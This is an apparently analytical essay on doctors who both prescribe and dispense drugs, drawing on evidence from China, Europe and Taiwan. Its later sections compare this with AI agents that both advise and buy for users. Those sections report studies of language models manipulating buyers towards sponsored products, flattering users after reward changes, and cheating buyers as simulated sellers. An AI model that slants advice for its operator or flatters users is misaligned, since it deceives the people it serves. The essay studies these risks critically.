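After adjusting for patients' age, illness and insurance, Fang and colleagues estimate that the ban cut drug spending per stay by 47% and raised other spending by 32%. The 47% cut is larger than the table suggests, partly because their method averages percentage changes, which gives small bills as much weight as large ones.

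Some of the saving comes from the lower price. Removing a 15% markup reduces a price by 13% even if doctors prescribe as before. For drugs that the hospitals supplied both before and after the ban, prices fell by about 16% and the quantity per stay fell by 16%. Patients received about as many different drugs as before, but less of each.

The fall in quantity is the important result, because a lower price should make patients want more medicine. Let m be the markup, γ the share of the bill that the patient pays, and α the weight a doctor gives to a yuan of income compared with a yuan of the patient's money. The ban saves the patient γm and costs the doctor m, which the doctor values at αm. From the doctor's point of view, the drug has become less attractive by

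(α − γ) × m

If doctors ignored their income, α would be zero and they would prescribe more after the ban, or the same amount if the patient's payment was fixed. When the patient pays 30% of the bill, the quantity prescribed falls only if the doctor values a yuan of their own income at more than 0.3 yuan of the patient's money. The quantity did fall, so profit must have motivated some of the prescribing.

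Doctors also provided more of other services, as the overtreatment model predicts. Spending on tests, beds and nursing, over which they have the most discretion, rose by 25–42%, while spending on medical materials hardly changed. Fang and colleagues' averages suggest that the extra spending replaced about 60% of the saving on drugs, although they conclude that it did so "almost fully". If bills at the township centres had grown as fast as those at the county hospitals, drugs would have cost 643 yuan and everything else 553. The centres charged 224 yuan less than that for drugs and 134 yuan more for other services. Total spending per stay fell by about 11% in the main estimate, which is not statistically significant, and by a statistically significant 13% in a version that follows individual doctors.

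The number of stays also fell, by 30% per doctor and 38% per health centre, relative to the county hospitals. Fang and colleagues attribute this to doctors admitting fewer patients once they earned less from each one. Patients may also have moved to the county hospitals, which would lower the number of stays at the health centres and raise it at the county hospitals. The mix of illnesses at the two kinds of hospital stayed much the same, but that doesn't show how many patients moved.

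In *Intended And Unintended Consequences Of China's Zero Markup Drug Policy*, Yi, Miller and colleagues (2015) report the opposite result for township centres across China. Drug revenue fell sharply and inpatient care doubled, which they attribute to the centres looking for other income. The single-county study can't overturn a national survey, but it has a comparison group that kept the markup. It remains unclear whether the ban increased or reduced inpatient care.

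### Where the lost income came back

National data show a similar pattern in spending. *Intended and unintended impacts of price changes for drugs and medical services* (Fu, Li and Yip, 2018) covers county hospitals in 1,880 counties from 2009 to 2014. Drug spending fell, spending on medical services rose and the total did not measurably change. The government had raised service fees to compensate hospitals, so much of that rise was intended. But hospitals that had relied most on drug income also billed more for tests and consumables such as dressings and implants, which the government had not intended.

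Other studies disagree about total spending. *Systematic Review of the Effect of a Zero-Markup Policy for Essential Drugs* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) reports that most of its 15 studies found considerable falls in both drug and total spending. Its results table is less favourable. In one city, spending gradually returned to or exceeded its old level, and in Beijing, spending on medical consumables gradually reduced the savings.

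*The Financial Impact of the ‘Zero-Markup Policy for Essential Drugs’ on Patients* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2015), one of the studies the review rates most highly, found that the cost of a visit fell by 11%. But it compares only two hospitals, so anything else that changed at either one would look like an effect of the ban. The review also reports, apparently for the same pair, that inpatient numbers rose by 16% at the hospital with the ban and 1% at the other. Bills that are 11% smaller for 16% more patients add up to about 3% more money in total (0.89 × 1.16 ≈ 1.03).

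*Patient Privileges in Medicine* (Gong, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most revealing study of who was left worse off by the ban. It covers 427,511 hospital stays for bone and joint problems in the city of Changsha between 2010 and 2018. Doctors can often treat these patients with either drugs or surgery, and the ban made surgery relatively more profitable. The comparison group is private hospitals, which the ban did not cover.

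| Change per stay after the ban | Ordinary patients | Patients who work in health care |
|---|---|---|
| Different drugs | −3.1 | +0.4 (not significant) |
| Operations | +0.14 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Diagnostic tests | +6.4 | −1.6 (not significant) |
| Total cost (yuan) | +1,668 | −378 (not significant) |

For ordinary patients, the total cost rose by about 30% of its earlier average, with no improvement in deaths or readmissions. Private hospitals did far fewer operations than public ones, so they don't reliably show how surgery in public hospitals would have changed without the ban. The comparison between ordinary patients and health workers is more convincing. Higher service fees alone would have raised health workers' bills too, but their bills did not rise, probably because they could judge a recommendation and refuse a needless operation. For other patients, treatment is a credence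 good, meaning they can't judge whether they need it, and the ban only changed which treatments hospitals could profit from overselling.

Hospitals could also switch to different drugs. *Moral hazard in physician prescribing behavior* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the ban exempted traditional Chinese medicine, and that insured patients spent more on it and less on Western drugs than uninsured patients did. *Will Canceling Drug Price Markup Reduce Medical Expenses* (2025) finds in outpatient claims from five cities that spending on Western drugs fell after the ban, but spending on ready-made traditional remedies rose by more, so total drug spending rose. The exemption explains this only if it covered ready-made products as well as loose herbs. If it did not, payments from manufacturers are a more likely cause.

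*Understanding Heterogeneous Drug Procurement Behaviour of Healthcare Institutions Under Pooled Procurement* (Zhao, Cheng and Feng, 2026) cites reports that manufacturers were still paying hidden rebates long after the markup ended. The study examines a later scheme in which the government buys common drugs in bulk by auction, leaving suppliers less margin for rebates. Hospitals and clinics that had relied most on those drugs bought far more of the substitutes outside the scheme, by as much as eleven times in one group.

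Zhao and colleagues suggest that these institutions were making up for lost income. But institutions that relied almost wholly on the auctioned drugs had bought very few substitutes, so even a return to ordinary buying would look like a huge increase. Institutions that had bought mostly substitutes cut back on them, a pattern that chance variation would also produce. The scheme also began in these provinces in January 2020, as the covid-19 pandemic was starting.

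### Switzerland, where the canton decides

Several European countries let some doctors dispense drugs, but they differ in how they pay them. Switzerland is the closest to the old East Asian arrangement. Federal rules fix drug prices, margins and insurance cover, while each canton decides whether doctors may dispense. The margin grows with the price of the drug, and by one estimate margins make up 28% of a dispensing family doctor's income.

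*Financial incentives and physician prescription behavior* (Burkhard, Schmid and Wüthrich, 2018) compared dispensing and non-dispensing doctors in German-speaking Switzerland from 2008 to 2012. It first estimated p, the probability that a doctor with given patients, training and local conditions would dispense. Each dispensing doctor got a weight of 1/p and each non-dispensing doctor a weight of 1/(1 − p). If 80% of doctors of a certain kind dispense, for example, one who doesn't gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 to make up for how few there are. The study then used the weighted data to predict each doctor's drug costs with and without dispensing.

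Statisticians call this method doubly robust because its estimate is right if either the model of who dispenses or the model of drug costs is right. It does not correct for differences that neither model includes. In its defence, the paper argues that most cantonal rules are decades old, so today's doctors did not shape them.

They found that dispensing raised annual drug costs per patient by 52% for general practitioners and 56% for specialists. All of the increase came from volume, which was 56% higher for general practitioners and 74% higher for specialists. The average price of a day's treatment was slightly lower for general practitioners and 20% lower for specialists, which fits the larger discounts that generic makers offer.

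Trottmann, Frueh and colleagues (2016), in *Physician drug dispensing in Switzerland*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed 101,784 patients of one insurer in the canton of Zurich for six months of 2013. Patients who got most of their drugs from a doctor had lower drug costs, used more generics and received more physician services of other kinds. Total health spending did not differ between the groups.

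The two studies measure different things. Burkhard and colleagues measure drug costs per patient for each doctor. If one family doctor prescribes all of a patient's 600 francs' worth of drugs, that doctor's cost is 600 francs, but if three doctors prescribe equal shares, each one's cost is 200. In Zurich, 59% of the patients who used pharmacies lived in urban centres, compared with 15% of those who got their drugs from doctors, and the pharmacy users saw more specialists. Dispensing doctors could therefore look expensive just because their patients see fewer other doctors.

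Trottmann and colleagues avoid this by adding up everything each patient received, but their adjustments probably hide some overprescribing. They compare patients with the same health spending in the previous year and the same illnesses, which they infer from the drugs the patients take. Patients whose doctor has overprescribed for years will look both expensive and ill on these measures. The study also leaves out anyone who received no drugs, so it misses the decision whether to prescribe at all. The Zurich result is probably too low and the 52% too high, but we can't tell from either study where the true figure lies between them.

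### England, where each item earns a fee

English general practices may dispense to patients who live in a designated rural area more than a mile from a pharmacy and ask for the service. In early 2018, 980 practices did so, about 14% of the total. The National Health Service (NHS) pays them a fee for each item dispensed, between £2.18 and £2.47 in 2018, however much medicine the item contains. It also repays the drug's list price, minus a "clawback" of up to 11% that recovers most of the discount practices get from wholesalers. A practice that buys at 15% below list price keeps 4% of the list price after an 11% clawback.

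*Financial incentives and prescribing behavior in primary care* (Bodnar, Gravelle and Gutacker, 2024) used quarterly data on every practice from 2011 to 2018. Drug costs per patient were 3.1% higher in dispensing practices. These practices issued 19.1% more prescriptions per patient, but each prescription contained 17% less medicine. These figures suggest that their patients received about the same amount of medicine overall (1.191 × 0.83 = 0.99). Practices earn a fee for each prescription, so splitting a two-month prescription into two one-month prescriptions earns them a second fee.

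Rural practices may differ from urban ones for reasons unrelated to what they earn. Bodnar and colleagues adjusted for patients' age, illnesses and poverty, then reweighted the practices so that dispensing and non-dispensing ones matched on these characteristics. Their third method used how rural a practice's location was to predict whether it dispensed, which works only if rural life does not itself affect prescribing. Rural life could well affect it, but patients who live miles from the surgery would normally want larger packages rather than smaller ones. All three methods gave the same pattern, so the finding on package size is probably sound.

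The 3.1% is also an average over all of a practice's patients, including those who use a pharmacy. The 980 practices have 3.1 million eligible patients, or about 3,200 each, which is 38% of an average practice's list. If the extra cost came entirely from these patients, it would be about 8% per eligible patient, still far below the Swiss estimate.

Bodnar and colleagues found that prescribing differed most from normal at practices with few eligible patients, even though practices with more of them have more to gain. They explain this by the fixed cost of running a dispensary, which means a practice with few eligible patients has to earn more from each. But they also cite a 2019 study by Goldacre and colleagues of four types of drug with a costly and a cheap version. In that study, dispensing practices were up to five times as likely to choose the costly version, and the tendency grew with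 the share of eligible patients. A small average effect may therefore hide larger effects for particular products that pay well.

### Austria, where doctors gain and lose the right

An Austrian general practitioner may run an on-site pharmacy if there is no public pharmacy within 6 kilometres, but loses that right if one opens within 4 kilometres. The doctor earns a markup on each drug. *Financial incentives and antibiotic prescribing patterns* (Stacherl, Renner and Weber, 2023) compares doctors who gained or gave up a pharmacy between 2016 and 2019 with doctors who had one throughout. Both groups practised in similar rural places and had chosen to dispense at some point, which removes much of the difference between town and country from the comparison.

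Patients whose doctors had no on-site pharmacy received 9.2% fewer antibiotics per 1,000 consultations. The data record only medicine that patients collected, so some of the gap may come from patients who never filled their prescriptions. The paper attributes the result to financial incentives as long as no more than 4% of prescriptions go unfilled. Elsewhere, the unfilled share has ranged from 1.7% in Sweden to 14.3% in Poland. By simple arithmetic, about 9% would have to go unfilled to account for the whole difference.

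For drugs in general, the Austrian evidence points the other way. Ahammer and Zilic (2017), in *Do Financial Incentives Alter Physician Prescription Behavior?*, found that dispensing doctors in the province of Upper Austria generated 33.2% higher drug costs per patient than other doctors. After adjusting for lasting differences between patients and between doctors, they found that dispensing doctors' costs were 5.9% lower. On weekends and public holidays, when doctors take turns on duty and patients cannot choose whom they see, dispensing doctors still prescribed less often but chose slightly more expensive drugs.

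Weekend patients are strangers with urgent complaints, so we can learn little from this test about the repeat prescriptions that make up much of a doctor's drug sales. But the fall from +33% to −6% shows how misleading it can be to simply compare rural dispensing doctors with other doctors.

### Why the estimates differ so much

| Country | What dispensing earns | Estimated effect of dispensing |
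|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | A margin that grows with the drug's price | Drug costs up by 52–56% per doctor's patient; lower drug costs in the Zurich patient study |
| England | A fee per item, plus any discount above the clawback | Drug costs up by 3.1%; 19% more prescriptions, each 17% smaller |
| Austria | A markup on each drug | Antibiotics up by about 10%; all drugs slightly down in Upper Austria |

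Part of the difference comes from what each country pays doctors for. Suppose a drug costs £10 a month. With a 20% margin and no fee, a doctor earns £6 on a three-month supply, whether it is prescribed all at once or monthly, and can earn more only by prescribing more medicine or a more expensive drug. With a fee of £2.40 an item and no margin, one three-month prescription earns £2.40, while three monthly ones earn £7.20 for the same amount of medicine. This fits well with the results, which show extra volume in Switzerland and extra packages in England.

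But selection matters at least as much as the type of payment. The results of the two Swiss studies differ more from each other than the English results do from the Austrian ones, even though the Swiss studies share the same payment rules. Rural doctors in England and Austria serve older people with fewer alternatives, and in Switzerland a doctor's share of each patient's care varies between town and country. The type of payment is still a good guide to what dispensing doctors will do more of, but the European studies are too inconsistent to show how much more.

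### A fixed budget that favoured drugs

Governments can also limit total spending instead of the profit on each drug. In 2002 Taiwan put its hospitals on a global budget, a fixed sum for all of them together. The insurer first used this budget to repay hospitals in full for drugs, then divided the rest among all other services, often paying for them at a discount.

Suppose the budget is 100, and hospitals bill 30 for drugs and 100 for all other care. Drugs are paid in full, which leaves 70 for other care, so each unit billed for other care brings in 0.70. A hospital that prescribes one more unit of drugs gets the full 1.00, while all hospitals share the resulting cut in payment for other care. Each hospital therefore has a reason to shift from other care to drugs, even though hospitals as a group gain nothing.

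*Global budgets and provider incentives* (Chou, Deily and colleagues, 2010) tested this with monthly outpatient drug spending by hospital department from 1999 to 2006. After the budget began, departments that relied heavily on drugs increased their drug spending relative to departments that used them less. The increase was larger in for-profit hospitals than in public and non-profit ones, which suggests money was the reason. The cap protected the insurer but made drugs more attractive to hospitals than before.

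China tried a different kind of cap, limiting drugs to 45% of revenue at its largest hospitals. A hospital that earns 50 from drugs and 50 from other care can comply by cutting drug sales to 41, or by keeping them at 50 and billing 11 more for tests. According to Fang and colleagues' summary of a 2019 study by Wu, drug spending fell, other spending rose and total spending stayed almost the same.

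### A margin ban, a flat fee or a separate pharmacist

| Remedy | Incentive it removes | Incentive it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Margin ban | Lawful profit from prescribing more drugs or more expensive ones | Hidden discounts and rebates; profit on tests, surgery and exempt products |
| Flat dispensing fee, with no margin | Profit from choosing a more expensive drug | Profit from whatever the fee counts, such as items or days of treatment |
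| Separate pharmacist | All profit from dispensing, unless the pharmacy pays the doctor | Rebates for choosing a brand; profit on tests and surgery |

China's ban seems to have reduced prescribing at least as much as separation did in Taiwan. The quantity of drugs fell by 16% in Fang's county, while Taiwanese clinics that lost their margin probably cut drug spending by 7–10% in the long run. The comparison is loose, because the first figure is for hospital patients and the second is mostly for people with minor illnesses. Still, a government that wants only to stop doctors prescribing for the markup does not need to take dispensing away from them, because most of that harm came from the payment rather than from combining the two roles.

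The shift to other services was much larger in China, but a separate pharmacist would not have prevented it. Doctors who lose the income from drugs look for something else to sell, whether they lose it to a markup ban or to a pharmacist. A Chinese hospital could sell hospital stays, scans and operations, while a small Taiwanese clinic had little to sell besides drugs. China later extended the ban to the 10% markup on consumables, as *Impact of zero-markup consumable policy and national procurement of coronary stents* describes, but hospitals could still profit from their other services.

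Using a separate pharmacist has two advantages that changing how doctors are paid does not. A second person reads the prescription, and the doctor no longer buys stock, so a wholesaler can't give the doctor a hidden discount on it. A margin ban works only if the regulator can find out what the hospital really paid, and South Korea's wholesalers allegedly hid this by invoicing clinics at the full price. But separation depends on knowing who really owns the pharmacy, which Taiwan's insurer could not establish.

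None of these remedies changes how a doctor's pay depends on sales. Gong and colleagues report that in China, bonuses linked to the revenue a doctor brings in can make up to 75% of the doctor's income. As long as doctors are paid this way, they have a reason to oversell whichever service still makes money.

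## Do AI assistants that both advise and act have the same conflict of interest?

Several companies now sell AI products that act as both an advising agent, which recommends what the user should do or buy, and an executing agent, which carries out the choice. According to *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026), Meta's Muse, launched in the United States in September 2026, reads its user's email, books travel, negotiates, pays by card and makes unsolicited suggestions. OpenAI's rival product is called Dots. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a television the user recently bought is on sale for $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

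A dispensing doctor has a conflict of interest because they earn the margin on a drug only if the patient takes it. Whether companies that offer AI assistants have the same conflict depends on who pays them and for what.

### Who earns when the user buys

Meta's plans come closest to the dispensing doctor's position. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts in October that Meta would charge businesses a fee when Muse helped them complete a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Most people use Muse for free, though heavier users can pay $20 or $100 a month. Shopping is the most common use, and the average purchase is over $200.

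At an assumed fee of 3%, a $200 purchase would bring Meta $6. Zuckerberg said that Meta already earns several hundred dollars a year from each American user of its apps, and that he expects Muse to bring in more. To earn $300 a year per user at that rate, Meta would need each user to spend $10,000 a year through Muse, or about 50 average purchases, so it must be counting on a higher fee, a lot of shopping or many paid subscriptions. Muse is also expensive to run, and *Meta's Muse AI*, by Sunny K S, links that cost to Zuckerberg's wish to start charging sooner.

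OpenAI currently earns nothing extra when a dot buys something. ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, lets dots pay without seeing the user's card details. OpenAI takes no cut of purchases for now, according to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026). Dots come only with paid plans, so OpenAI receives the same subscription fee whether the user buys or not. If anything, a flat subscription gives the company a reason to have dots do too little, because each task uses computing power. OpenAI cited improved efficiency when it extended Dots to a cheaper plan in December, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026).

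That could change. In September 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT and charged merchants a small fee on each sale. Fortune (2025) described it as a way to make money from 700 million weekly users, many of whom paid nothing. OpenAI soon dropped that approach, but it still has the same reason to look for such revenue, because most users still don't pay. According to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026), ChatGPT now has 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom nearly 100 million, or about 8%, pay.

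Google opened its Universal Cart in the United States in October 2026, with Nike, Sephora, Target and Walmart among the sellers. The cart lets people using Google's search engine or its Gemini assistant collect products from several shops. *Google's Universal Cart reaches US Search and Gemini, but not YouTube* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google has not disclosed what the sellers pay or how the cart ranks products.

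| Product | Company's income when the user buys | Company's other income |
|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | Planned fee from the seller | Advertising in Meta's other apps; optional subscriptions |
| Dots (OpenAI) | None for now | Subscriptions |
| Universal Cart (Google) | Not disclosed | Mainly advertising |

Advertising can create a conflict even without a fee on sales. Meta earned $63.1 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, and it would not want to lose a shop that buys many of its advertisements. Meta has promised to keep advertising out of Muse and to keep users' conversations away from its advertising systems. As Constantin points out, the promise about conversations is only a policy until Meta releases a planned version that prevents the company from seeing the user's workspace.

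### What a seller's fee could change

Like a drug margin, a fee on sales could affect whether an agent recommends buying anything, how much it suggests spending and which product it recommends. The operator earns nothing if the agent advises the user to repair an old television. With a fixed percentage fee, it earns twice as much on a $400 television as on a $200 one. If some sellers pay higher fees than others, it earns most by sending buyers to them. It would also lose money by helping users get refunds if it had to return its fee. At a 3% fee, the $300 price match in OpenAI's example would cost it $9.

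Shoppers are better protected than patients in some respects. When a Japanese doctor chose a more expensive drug, insurance paid most of the cost, but someone who buys a television usually pays the whole price and has reason to notice it. Televisions and flights are also easier to judge than blood-pressure tablets.

Users can't easily judge an agent's search. A person who asks for a good hotel under $200 can tell whether the room was clean, but not whether the agent passed over a better one at $150. The search is therefore close to a credence good, even when the hotel is not. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (2026) made a similar point about the agents themselves in its statement on the UK launch of Muse, writing that suppliers "will always have far more information than their customers do" about how agents work and what can go wrong.

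ChatGPT Wallet asks the user to approve every purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan. The approval screen shows the items, the total and the card, which protects well against unwanted purchases but less well against poor advice, because a user who sees only the chosen hotel has nothing to compare it with. OpenAI expects people to eventually delegate purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time. An agent with a monthly grocery limit of $500 could then pick the more expensive brand every week and still stay under the limit.

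The CMA says ordinary consumer law already applies. A supplier may not mislead customers or leave out key information, and its terms must be fair. Meta changed its terms for Muse after several weeks of talks with the CMA. A commission that affects recommendations could plausibly count as key information, but the CMA's advice on agents focuses on what they may access, how freely they may act and who is responsible when something goes wrong.

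### Models that are told to sell

The language models behind these products will slant their advice if an operator asks them to. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, discussed below, summarises two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book, some through ordinary search and others by talking to a chatbot. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so on average they were no better or worse than the others. Many more people chose a sponsored book when a chatbot actively promoted them than when search results placed them favourably.

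*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) shows how models did this. When told to persuade, they described sponsored books and other books very differently:

| Feature of the model's description | Sponsored books compared with others |
|---|---|
| Superlatives and emotional language | +96 percentage points |
| Caveats, warnings or dampening language | −55 points |
| Flat, perfunctory description | −42 points |
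| Outright false claims | +3 points |
| Length | +67 words |

The models relied mostly on emphasis. A buyer would find this hard to notice, because any single remark about a book could be sincere and the pattern appears only across many conversations. Some models presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. Laws against false advertising would cover the few invented claims but little else.

The harm to buyers is less clear. After choosing, people could keep the book or take a dollar instead, and those steered by the chatbot were not significantly less likely to keep it. They may have been equally happy, since taste in books varies and the sponsored ones were no worse on average. But the test is crude, and few people know what a book is worth to them before reading it.

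Flights give a clearer measure of harm because the buyer can lose a definite sum. In an earlier test of 23 leading models, most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much when their instructions gently favoured it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), by a second team, repeated the work on a mostly different set of models, ten open-source and two from OpenAI, running each experiment 100 times per model. It found much the same behaviour. Its main estimate for the open-source models was 0.81 on the statistical model's scale, close to the original 0.86.

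The same study found that users can reduce sponsored recommendations without a regulator by adding a request of roughly twenty words to their question. As the paper's title suggests, they should ask for a table, which puts the two prices side by side. The most effective wording cut sponsored recommendations to zero in the two OpenAI models and by a factor of 47 on average in the open-source models, which would reduce a rate of 70% to about 1.5%.

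Asking the agent for a table of options works for a user who thinks to ask and reads the answer. It is less useful when the agent makes the first suggestion, or when it buys within a spending limit and reports afterwards. The user must also be able to compare the columns. A table would show that one flight is double the price of another much more readily than it would show that a medical test is unnecessary.

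An agent could also favour a sponsor through the questions it asks, a possibility that *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines. Suppose a sponsor's laptop has an excellent screen and a poor battery. If the agent asks only how much the user cares about the screen, it can honestly recommend that laptop based on the answer. A doctor could do the same by asking about symptoms that would justify prescribing a profitable drug. The study used simulated shoppers, so it cannot show how often real people would be misled.

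None of these experiments tested Muse or Dots. They show how models respond to instructions that researchers wrote, but they don't measure how often companies write such instructions.

### Slant without an instruction

One version of the e-book experiments gave sponsored books favourable placement but did not ask the model to persuade anyone. The differences in the table above almost disappeared, and the model described sponsored and other books in nearly the same way on all seven features measured.

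The Japanese doctors in Iizuka's study favoured drugs with larger margins without being told to, but the e-book result suggests that a model gives its operator's profit almost no weight until the operator asks it to. The operator keeps the money, and the model has no income of its own.

But the result covers only how the model described the books. Even if the model described every book fairly, favourable placement could still lead more people to a sponsored one. An operator that earns a fee could therefore adjust the ranking of the products given to the model without changing its instructions, and a user who examined the conversation would find nothing wrong with it.

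Models can also lean towards some products when no operator has a stake. According to *Selective Elicitation*, Allouah and colleagues found that shopping agents respond differently to a "sponsored" label than to a platform's endorsement. At least one of these must affect what an agent picks, so the platform that assigns them has influence over the choice. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) studies models' bias towards particular brands and whether sellers can overcome it with the text they publish. Some of its experiments used made-up brands with invented clinical trials and fake dermatologist endorsements to find the upper limit of such manipulation, so honest marketing would presumably have less effect.

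An AI assistant's preference for well-known brands resembles the habit of the Japanese doctors who kept prescribing the same version of a drug. It can cost the buyer money, but it is not a conflict of interest, because the adviser gains nothing. The preference would remain even if the operator received no fee, or if a second agent made the purchase on the first agent's recommendation.

### AI systems that renew prescriptions

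The closest parallel is in medicine. In January 2026 the US state of Utah announced a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for long-term conditions without a doctor approving each one. The trial excluded painkillers and drugs for attention deficit disorder, and doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Doctronic charged $4 a renewal at the start. Patients still collect the medicine from an ordinary pharmacy, so prescribing and dispensing remain separate.

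Doctronic therefore earns no drug margin under the trial, and because the system only renews existing prescriptions, it has little influence over which drug the patient takes. The company does earn $4 per renewal, which could encourage shorter prescriptions, as the fee per item seems to have done in English practices. Twelve monthly renewals would bring in $48 a year and four quarterly ones $16, for the same amount of medicine. If the company collects the fee only when it renews, it also forgoes $4 whenever the system tells a patient to stop the drug or see a doctor first. Charging for the assessment, whatever its outcome, would avoid this.

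Some telehealth companies arrange prescriptions and also sell the drugs. The American company Hims & Hers offers hair-loss and weight-loss treatments to patients who pay for themselves. Clinicians in affiliated practices write the prescriptions, and affiliated pharmacies supply many of the drugs. US federal law makes it a crime to pay someone for prescribing a drug covered by Medicare or another federal programme. That law mostly doesn't apply when the patient pays the whole bill, although some states have broader laws. South Korea's Doctor Now also concentrated on uninsured drugs. In both countries, a company can most easily keep the profit from combining prescribing and selling when no insurer is paying. An AI system that replaced the clinician in such a company would still work for a seller that profits from the prescription.

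### Rewards other than money

A model earns no money, but its developer trains it by scoring its answers and adjusting it to give more answers that score well. If the scores favour one kind of advice for reasons other than the user's benefit, training could bias the model towards that advice, much as the profit margin on drugs can bias a doctor who sells them.

User approval is one such score. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. The company later said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language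 Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) supports the company's explanation. It found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one.

The pressure to please users is more like patient demand than the drug margin. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic for a cold because the patient expects one may earn nothing from it, as in South Korea after separation. A subscription can strengthen this pressure, because a company that depends on renewals needs to please its users. OpenAI takes no sales fee, which removes one source of bad advice from Dots, but the pressure to please users remains.

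Rewards for completed tasks could instead bias an agent toward recommending action. Suppose a developer gives an agent one point for each successful purchase in training and none when the conversation ends without one. Telling a user they don't need a new tent then scores the same as a failed payment. A careful developer would also reward good advice against buying. That is harder to score than a purchase, which a computer can verify, because someone has to judge whether the user needed the tent.

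Researchers could test for this conflict directly by training two copies of the same model, rewarding one for every purchase and the other only for purchases that leave the user better off. They could then ask both for advice without letting either buy anything. If the first still recommended more purchases, its advice would itself be biased, and giving execution to a separate agent would not remove the bias.

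An agent's advice may also depend on which purchases it can complete. United Airlines has said it will block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its site. An agent that recommends only flights it can book would leave out United's, even when one was the cheapest, but an adviser that never books would have no reason to. *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) describes a common standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol, that lets an agent find a shop's products, fill a cart and pay. Only 26 sites had adopted it by September 2026. Meta is developing its own standard with partners including Shopify and Walmart.

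OpenAI's Instant Checkout showed how hard it can be to separate convenience from profit. At the launch in 2025, OpenAI said that merchants' fees did not influence its product results. But when several merchants sold the same item, their ranking depended partly on whether they offered Instant Checkout, as well as on price, quality and availability. Users had good reason to want this, since Instant Checkout saved them a step. However, the merchants who offered it also paid OpenAI a fee, so the ranking could favour paying merchants even if OpenAI did not intend it to.

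## What would a split between advising and executing AI agents have to separate?

Suppose one company runs the advising agent that recommends a laptop, and another runs the executing agent that orders it. The medical reforms in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan support such a split only if four premises hold:

1. The adviser gains when the user acts on the advice.
2. Removing that gain changes the advice.
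3. It is possible to keep the two roles apart.
4. No other motive restores the slant.

This argument is an inference from the health evidence. Published proposals for AI agents rest mostly on agency law, competition policy or safety, and none appears to be based on the separation of prescribing and dispensing. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) come closest in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief. They compare the duty they want for AI companies with a physician's duty to put the patient's welfare first, but do not mention doctors who sell drugs.

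### Whose gain, and whose motive?

A dispensing doctor both chose the drug and kept the margin, whereas with an AI agent, a model makes the recommendation and its operator keeps the money. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt notes that self-interest is the main cause of disloyalty in human agents, but that evidence of it in AI agents is limited, though growing. The operator's gain therefore affects the recommendation only if it influences the model, whether through instructions, training or the list of products the model can choose from.

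It can easily reach the model. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated a market in which copies of GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model, played four sellers and four buyers. Each buyer is equally likely to have a small problem or a big one, and only the sellers know which. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and cures only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and cures both. A cure is worth 10 to the buyer. The seller diagnoses, treats and charges, much as a dispensing doctor does.

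Sellers with no stated goal and sellers told to pursue their own earnings both tried to cheat when the rules allowed it. Dishonesty almost disappeared among sellers told to care about fairness or overall welfare, although in repeated play those told to care about fairness gave the expensive treatment to many more buyers who didn't need it. This seems to conflict with the e-book experiments, where models barely slanted their descriptions until someone told them to persuade. The models' roles probably explain the difference, since the e-book models were helping a shopper, while Erlei and Meub's instructions made each seller a player with its own earnings.

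Removing doctors' profit from dispensing drugs changed their prescribing only partly. Drug spending fell modestly at Taiwanese clinics that lost their margin, and most South Korean patients with viral illness still got antibiotics. An operator can change a model's goal by writing one sentence, which no government could do to a doctor. But the operator who writes that sentence also earns the fee for carrying out the advice. The case for a split is that it removes the operator's financial reason to write instructions that skew the advice.

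Publishing the agent's goal might bring some of the same benefits. In an earlier study by Erlei, *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), human sellers could delegate their decisions to a model and choose its goal. According to Erlei and Meub, sellers who delegated to a model with a visible, considerate goal outcompeted self-interested sellers. When buyers could not see the goal, they trusted AI sellers less than human ones.

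An adviser can keep a profit as long as the profit does not depend on the recommendation. In the simulated market, suppose buyers can see which treatment they received, and the seller charges 3 for the cheap one and 7 for the expensive one. The seller earns 1 either way (3 − 2 and 7 − 6), so it has no reason to recommend the wrong treatment. In theory, buyers should insist on prices like these, and total earnings in the market would double from 12 to 24. Similarly, a shopping agent's operator that earned $2 on any purchase would have no reason to favour one television over another, though it would still have a reason to recommend buying one. Charging for each consultation instead would remove that reason too.

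GPT-5.1 buyers focused on low prices and ignored the incentives those prices gave sellers, so they did not insist on equal margins. As a result, letting buyers see the treatment worked no better than having no rules. Letting them recognise sellers who had cheated them before had small and inconsistent effects. The study ran 15 to 50 markets per condition on a single model, and newer models may buy more shrewdly. It also did not separate diagnosis from treatment. A direct test of the split would have one agent diagnose for a fixed fee and another sell the treatment.

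### Can the slant outlast the split?

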